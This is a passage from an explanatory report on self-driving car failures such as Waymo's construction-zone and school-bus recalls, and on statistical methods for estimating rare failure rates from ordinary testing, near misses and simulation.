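A detailed description of a repair doesn't prove that the company found the cause. Waymo reported that its June 2026 update improved the recognition of freeway construction zones, gave them priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on June 25. Between October 1 and November 9, according to AutoSpies, its cars were in 11 more incidents involving closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents, according to The Straits Times. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country.

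The June repair may have worked in the situations it was meant for, and the later incidents may have had a different cause. It may also have removed only some of the original causes. Waymo's "and/or" makes it hard to tell which explanation is right.

A recall over school buses raises the same doubt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that Waymo cars sometimes stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went off. Waymo said it had fully deployed the repair by November 17, 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the known incidents happened after that date. This doesn't prove that the rate rose, because Waymo's fleet has grown and people may report a problem more often once they have heard of it. But if the repair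 had removed the cause, there should have been few new incidents.

Waymo claims that its November 2024 software "significantly reduced" the likelihood of a collision with gates and chains, but gives no figures. The last of the 16 collisions happened on December 11, while Waymo was still installing the update across its fleet. Waymo doesn't say which version that car was running.

### What the case files leave out

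Severe or puzzling events attract investigators, so the errors with a public explanation are not a random sample. NHTSA (2024) opened an investigation of Waymo about a week before the utility-pole crash, starting with 22 incidents such as collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. According to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*, the investigation eventually covered 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury. When NHTSA closed the case in 2025, it cited Waymo's recalls for the pole and the barriers, which together account for only 17 collisions.

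Testing also affects which errors lead to crashes. Before releasing the software, developers fix many of the errors that ordinary tests reveal, so the errors that remain are mostly ones the tests missed. Crashes would therefore tend to look strange even if ordinary testing were extremely good at preventing severe errors.

The reports also leave out the successes. In April 2026, six Waymo cars failed to recognise signs for closed ramps in Phoenix, but Waymo hasn't published how many closed ramps its cars handled correctly. Six failures at 12 closed ramps would suggest that the software could barely recognise such signs, while six at 60,000 might be the ordinary error rate of a good detector. Without that number, we can't tell whether the failures were a new kind of error or the usual kind in a place where it mattered more.

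An investigation can also close without answering the question that prompted it. In October 2023, NHTSA began investigating whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It closed the case after Cruise recalled the cars over how they behaved after a collision.

In some crashes, it is unclear whether software was driving. On October 13, 2026, a Tesla entered a closed stretch of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on. Investigators have not independently confirmed his account, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), so the crash can't yet count as evidence about FSD's perception.

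### Novel events or missing tests?

The companies tend to present their failures as novel. Cruise called the bus collision a "singular incident", and Waymo called arrangements like the towed pickup "exceptionally rare". The number of possible combinations of conditions supports this claim. The pole crash needed four conditions at once, and 50 such conditions can form 230,300 different sets of four, so it is easier to see which set engineers should have tested after a crash than before it.

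NHTSA's descriptions fit the opposite reading, that ordinary testing in the right driving conditions would have caught the errors. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) quotes the agency as saying that several Waymo collisions involved "clearly visible objects". The construction zones in Phoenix were planned in advance. Glare and fog are familiar to drivers. A simulator can run 230,300 scenes if engineers know which conditions to include.

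The second reading is more convincing for the barriers, the construction zones and Tesla's crashes in poor visibility, because a developer could have named these conditions beforehand and counted the errors in each. It is plausible for the bus, because a team that changes how its software treats hidden objects has a good reason to test what happens when a hidden object slows down. The team might not think to test an object that hides part of itself, though.

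The pickup is the strongest case for novelty, but even that error would probably have been easy to reproduce. Two Waymo cars hit the same pickup within minutes, which suggests that the software failed fairly reliably in that situation, though other Waymo cars may have passed it safely. A single staged test might have exposed the fault, but someone at Waymo would first have had to think of a pickup being towed backwards with its wheels turned and its body partly in the next lane.

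## Can the rate of rare failures be estimated from ordinary test results?

Recall reports describe how particular failures happened, but not how often to expect others. The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to drive many miles and count the failures. Even a count of zero sets an upper limit on the rate.

Suppose each mile independently has a probability F of producing a failure. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of F at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

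F ≈ 3/n

because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. To show that a car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company therefore needs about 300 million miles without one. If one happens along the way, the requirement rises to about 474 million.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock made this calculation for the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Measuring a safer car's rate as precisely would take even more miles, because deaths would be rarer. Injuries are more common, so testing for them takes far fewer miles. At the human rate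 of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has now passed 270 million driverless miles, so driving the required distance is now feasible. The harder problem is that those miles were driven with different versions of the software and in different conditions.

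### Updates and changing conditions

Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives new software every six weeks, so each version drives 24 million miles. If nobody dies, the upper bound on that version's death rate is 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than ten times the human rate. The company can reduce this bound by including the miles driven by earlier versions, but only if it assumes that the new version is at least as safe. That assumption can be wrong. The Cruise car that hit a bus in 2023 was running software with a fault that an update had introduced ten weeks earlier.

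A change in conditions causes the same problem. If a fleet has driven 300 million miles without a death, but only 3 million of them in snow, the upper bound for snow is 100 deaths per 100 million miles. If the fleet then expands to a city where a fifth of its miles are in snow, its record would be compatible with 20 deaths per 100 million miles there from snow alone.

The formula also treats every mile as an independent trial, but failures can come in clusters. For example, two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup within minutes of each other. A million miles on the same few streets may contain far fewer independent tests than a million miles across a country.

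### Agreement on the line

Counting failures also requires knowing when one has happened. For a perception network, that normally means labelling images by hand. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate a network's accuracy on shifted images without labelling them, by measuring how often pairs of networks gave the same answer, right or wrong.

Across more than 20 benchmarks, they found that whenever ID and OOD accuracy fell close to a line on the probit scale, ID and OOD agreement did too, and the two lines had almost the same slope and offset. On the satellite images, for example, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. A developer can therefore find the line from agreement and use it for accuracy:

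1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled ID images.
2. For each pair of networks, measure how often they agree on ID images and on unlabelled OOD images.
3. Convert these agreement rates to the probit scale and fit a line with slope a and offset b.
4. Check that the pairs lie close to the line.
5. Estimate each network's OOD accuracy as Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b).

Suppose the fitted line has a slope of 0.9 and an offset of −0.3. A network with 95% ID accuracy has an ID probit of 1.645, so its estimated OOD probit is 0.9 × 1.645 − 0.3 = 1.18, which corresponds to an accuracy of 88%.

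A more elaborate version also uses each network's own agreement with the others. Its average error was 1.3 percentage points on the satellite images and 1.45 on CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog. The error was about 5 points on the tissue slides and the wildlife camera photos, but neither accuracy nor agreement follows a tight line there, so a developer would have learned at step 4 not to trust the estimate. The networks don't have to be independent. Versions saved during a single training run gave average errors of 2.2 points on a remade CIFAR-10 test and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

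Baek and colleagues found that the slopes and offsets match only for neural networks, and did not explain why. Even for neural networks, the match is imperfect. On another remake of CIFAR-10, the slopes were 0.768 and 0.839, and the average error was 3.9 points, even though both lines fit the data almost perfectly.

#### How well estimates without labels work

*ODP-Bench*, from 2025, compares ten methods of this kind on 29 OOD datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It scores each method by the rank correlation between its predictions and the models' true accuracies. The methods include agreement and a popular method based on confidence. The confidence method finds the confidence threshold at which the share of ID answers above it equals ID accuracy, then estimates OOD accuracy as the share of OOD answers above the same threshold.

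| OOD test | Agreement | Confidence threshold | Methods above 0.7, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 5 |
| Satellite images | 0.859 | 0.964 | 4 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.508 | 0.669 | 0 |
| Blond men in CelebA | 0.162 | 0.392 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | −0.530 | 0.052 | 1 |
| Tissue slides | −0.637 | 0.296 | 2 |

On the last two tests, choosing the model with the highest agreement-based estimate would tend to select a worse one. Most methods did well on artificially damaged images, which earlier studies had used most often, so those studies probably overstated how well the methods work. A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee accurate estimates, since a method that overestimated every model by 20 points could still rank them perfectly.

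Newer methods use more of the network's output, but none has clearly solved the problem. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, combine the network's confidence with how evenly its answers are spread across the classes, so a network that confidently calls everything a car would score badly. They report that their preferred measure, the nuclear norm, is the most robust of those they tested. In *ODP-Bench*, however, its rank correlation ranges from 0.93 on damaged CIFAR-10 images to −0.78 on toxic comments. Deng and colleagues caution that such combined measures may work poorly when some classes are far more common than others, as is normal on roads. In the driving images that Mahin and colleagues used for training, cars outnumbered buses by about 50 to 1.

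*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) estimates accuracy from the network's raw scores, before they are converted to probabilities. It learns which regions of these scores tend to contain correct answers. If an image's scores fall far from all of these regions, it counts the network's answer as a guess. In the paper's own comparison, the method's two versions had average errors of 0.3 and 0.5 points on a Waterbirds test, compared with 1.6 for the confidence threshold. But on damaged CIFAR-100 pictures their errors were about 7 points, compared with 2.4 for the best older method.

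#### Agreement on a wrong answer

Shared shortcuts are the most serious problem for estimating accuracy from agreement between models. Several bird classifiers that rely only on the background could fall from 95% accuracy to 50% at a new site and still all give the same answers. The fitted line would have a slope of 1 and an offset of 0, so the method would predict 95% accuracy there.

On the datasets with spurious correlations, Liang and colleagues found that agreement rates also followed a curve, which lay above the true accuracy curve. A developer could tell from the bend that a straight line is the wrong model, but could not tell without labels how far the true accuracy lies below the agreement curve.

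Even when agreement works well, its estimates are far too coarse for rare failures. An average estimation error of 1.3 percentage points is 13 times the error rate of a detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are more common than crashes, and each one contains more information than a simple record of whether a crash happened. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, describes how the largest values in big samples behave. Engineers use it to estimate, for example, how high a flood to expect once in 1,000 years from a much shorter record. For driving, the procedure would be:

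1. Choose a number that measures how close each event came to a failure, such as the braking a car needed to avoid a collision.
2. Record the most extreme values over many miles.
3. Fit a curve to how quickly they become rarer.
4. Extend the curve to the value at which a failure occurs.

The measure could also be a detection margin, which is how far a detector's confidence score for a real pedestrian exceeded the threshold for reporting one.

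Here is an invented record of 1 million miles:

| Braking needed | Events |
|---|---|
| More than 4 m/s² | 10,000 |
| More than 5 m/s² | 1,000 |
| More than 6 m/s² | 100 |
| More than 7 m/s² | 10 |

Each extra 1 m/s² of required braking makes events ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, the car will need to brake at more than 10 m/s², which is beyond what its brakes can deliver, and will therefore collide about once per 100 million miles. This estimate requires a three-hundredth of the distance needed to count collisions directly.

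The theory gives reasons to expect one of a few standard shapes far enough into the tail, but the data may not extend that far. The theory also doesn't help if the most severe events have a different cause. Suppose that once every 10 million miles, the car detects a person carrying a mattress too late to stop. The true rate is then 11 collisions per 100 million miles, eleven times the estimate. There is a 90% chance that the record of 1 million miles contains no such event, and the fit would then look perfect.

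Near misses with people carrying mattresses might give some warning, but only if the car sometimes detects such people late and still stops in time. If it detects them either early enough or not at all, there are no near misses to extrapolate from. Detection margins have a similar weakness, because a person the detector misses completely may have no confidence score.

### A test on language models

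In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this type of extrapolation in another field by checking whether a small test could predict the most dangerous response a language model would give across a much larger number of requests.

A model's answers vary when someone repeats the same request, so each request has some probability p of producing a given harmful answer. This probability plays the role of the near-miss measure, because it can be above zero even if no harmful answer appears in the test. The method has four steps:

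1. Estimate p for each request in a small test.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to one request in n, where n is the number of requests the model will receive in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of test requests each have at least a 0.1% chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest 0.1% each have at least a 1% chance. Extending a straight line through these two points would give the riskiest request in 100,000 about a 13% chance. A developer who tested only 1,000 requests would therefore expect a far riskier request in use than any in the test.

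Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To check the forecasts, they generated up to 100,000 requests for each substance. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest p among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% were.

The average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within one power of ten, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least about 3.5 powers of ten. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms, but a small probability matters when a system handles billions of requests.

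The comparison with a simpler method tests more directly whether ordinary results predict rare failures. The simpler method fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the requests instead of using only the ten highest. The researchers used both methods to predict how common requests with a p above a given level would be, when almost none had appeared in the test. The predictions from the ten highest scores were wrong by a factor of about 6 or 7 on average. The bell curve's were wrong by a factor of about 2,000 with 100 test requests and about 11,000 with 1,000, presumably because most of the extra data described ordinary requests more precisely.

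Jones and colleagues' results are good evidence that the tail of a distribution can follow the same pattern across a hundredfold increase in scale, and that the middle of the distribution can be a very poor guide to the tail. But they did not study distribution shift. The test and deployment requests came from the same source, so the results don't show whether the method would work if people invented a new way of asking for harmful instructions. Their largest deployments were also at most 1,000 times the size of the test.

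A developer could get a similar probability for driving by simulating a recorded scene many times with small random changes and measuring how often the car fails. The forecast would apply to the kinds of scene in the recordings and the kinds of change in the simulator.

### Making failures common in simulation

In a simulator, developers can make rare conditions common and then weight the results to correct for it, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose 1% of a car's trips have heavy rain, but a developer simulates heavy rain in half of 10,000 trips. Each failure in rain then counts as 0.01/0.5, or 0.02 of a failure. If the car fails 50 times in rain and never in dry weather, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02 / 10,000, or one in 10,000 trips. Ordinary sampling would probably have produced only about one failure.

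If a situation x has probability p(x) on the road and q(x) in the test, each failure in that situation has a weight of p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure rate is correct on average as long as every situation in which the car could fail has some chance of appearing in the test. It is hard to know which situations to make common in the test when failures are too rare to show a pattern.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, solved this by learning from weaker versions of the same system:

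1. During training, record each starting situation, the version of the system and whether it failed.
2. Train a second network to predict the probability of failure, f, from the situation and the version.
3. Draw situations at random and keep each with a probability equal to the square root of f, so that dangerous ones appear more often.
4. Run the final system in these situations and give each failure a smaller weight the more the selection favoured its situation.

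One experiment used simulated cars that had to drive along randomly generated tracks without hitting a wall. Finding one failure took a median of 1,000 runs on random tracks, but only 5 when each run used the track that a failure predictor rated most dangerous out of many random ones. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 11,000 random runs or 750 guided by the predictor. For a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and fell about once in 110,000 runs, the same estimate took 510,000 random runs or 15,000 guided ones.

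The method also helped choose between systems. Among 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never failed in random testing, so random testing could not rank them. The version selected with the guided test was more than three times as reliable as the one selected with random testing.

The predictor selects situations by their relative danger, so it doesn't require an estimate of how often the final system fails. It does require that the final system fail in situations similar to those where earlier systems failed. Mania and Sra's finding that stronger image networks get right nearly everything that weaker ones do gives this some support. Kaplun and colleagues found images on which better networks do worse, which is evidence against it, as is the Cruise update that introduced a new fault.

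If the assumption fails, guided testing can be less likely than random testing to reveal a fault. Suppose one trip in 10,000 includes an articulated bus that hides its own front, and only the newest software crashes there. The predictor has learned from older versions that such scenes are safe, so the selection keeps only 1% of them, compared with 10% of all scenes. The bus then appears in one guided run in 100,000, which makes a guided run a tenth as likely as a random run to reveal the fault.

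Uesato and colleagues recognise that the estimate will often be too low if the predictor underestimates the risk of some situations. One remedy is to run random tests alongside the guided ones and use the random estimate if it finds several failures. This takes at most twice as much testing as random tests alone, but it doesn't help with failures too rare for random tests to find. For the humanoid, they also used a predictor that assigns higher risk to situations unlike those in its training data. That may help with a new hazard if its starting conditions look unusual.

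Adaptive stress testing instead uses a search program that controls disturbances in the simulator, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements, and looks for the most likely sequence that ends in a failure. If one crash requires three independent disturbances that each have a 1% chance, its probability is one in a million. Another that requires four has a probability of one in 100 million, so the program should report the first. Engineers can then fix that failure, but the search doesn't add up the probabilities of all the others, so it doesn't give a failure rate.

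The search usually works by rewarding disturbances that bring the car closer to a crash, so, like extrapolation from near misses, it depends on failures developing gradually. And no simulation method can find a crash with a mattress carrier if the simulator contains no mattresses, or makes them unrealistically easy for the detector to recognise.

### When a new cause takes over

Extreme value methods and importance sampling can both give a wrong estimate with a narrow margin of error when most real failures come from a cause absent from the data. Checking whether models agree gives warning when they rely on different shortcuts, but not when they all share one. Counting real failures eventually includes every cause, but a new cause may not appear in the count until someone has been hurt.

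Some of these problems are easy to detect. A hundred labelled photographs from the new site would be enough to show that the bird classifiers' accuracy had fallen from 95% to around 50%. A developer can check a forecast based on near misses against the first real failures. If a forecast of one collision per 100 million miles were correct, the probability of two in the first 10 million would be only 0.5%. Even a single collision would be informative if the car never braked, because the forecast is based on a pattern of late braking.

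To find a new cause of failure before a collision, engineers need data that don't depend on the software detecting its own errors. They could have people label a random sample of ordinary drives, or compare the camera system's detections with those of a separate lidar system. They would need to repeat this after each major update, because an old sample can't reveal a fault that the update introduced.

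Once engineers have identified a hazard, its failure rate is much easier to estimate. For example, they can count how often cars encounter people carrying mattresses, which doesn't require observing any failures, and stage encounters on a test track to measure how often the car fails to stop. Multiplying the two rates gives the failure rate for that hazard. If a car encounters one such person every 100,000 miles and fails to stop in 2% of staged encounters, the rate is 20 collisions per 100 million miles, as long as the staged encounters resemble real ones.

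Hazards that nobody has named are harder to account for, but a formula developed by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good can estimate how often new kinds will appear. It uses the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If a log of 10 million miles contains 40 such kinds, the fleet should meet a new kind about once every 250,000 miles. The estimate depends on how finely people divide hazards into kinds, and it doesn't predict how the car will respond to a new one.
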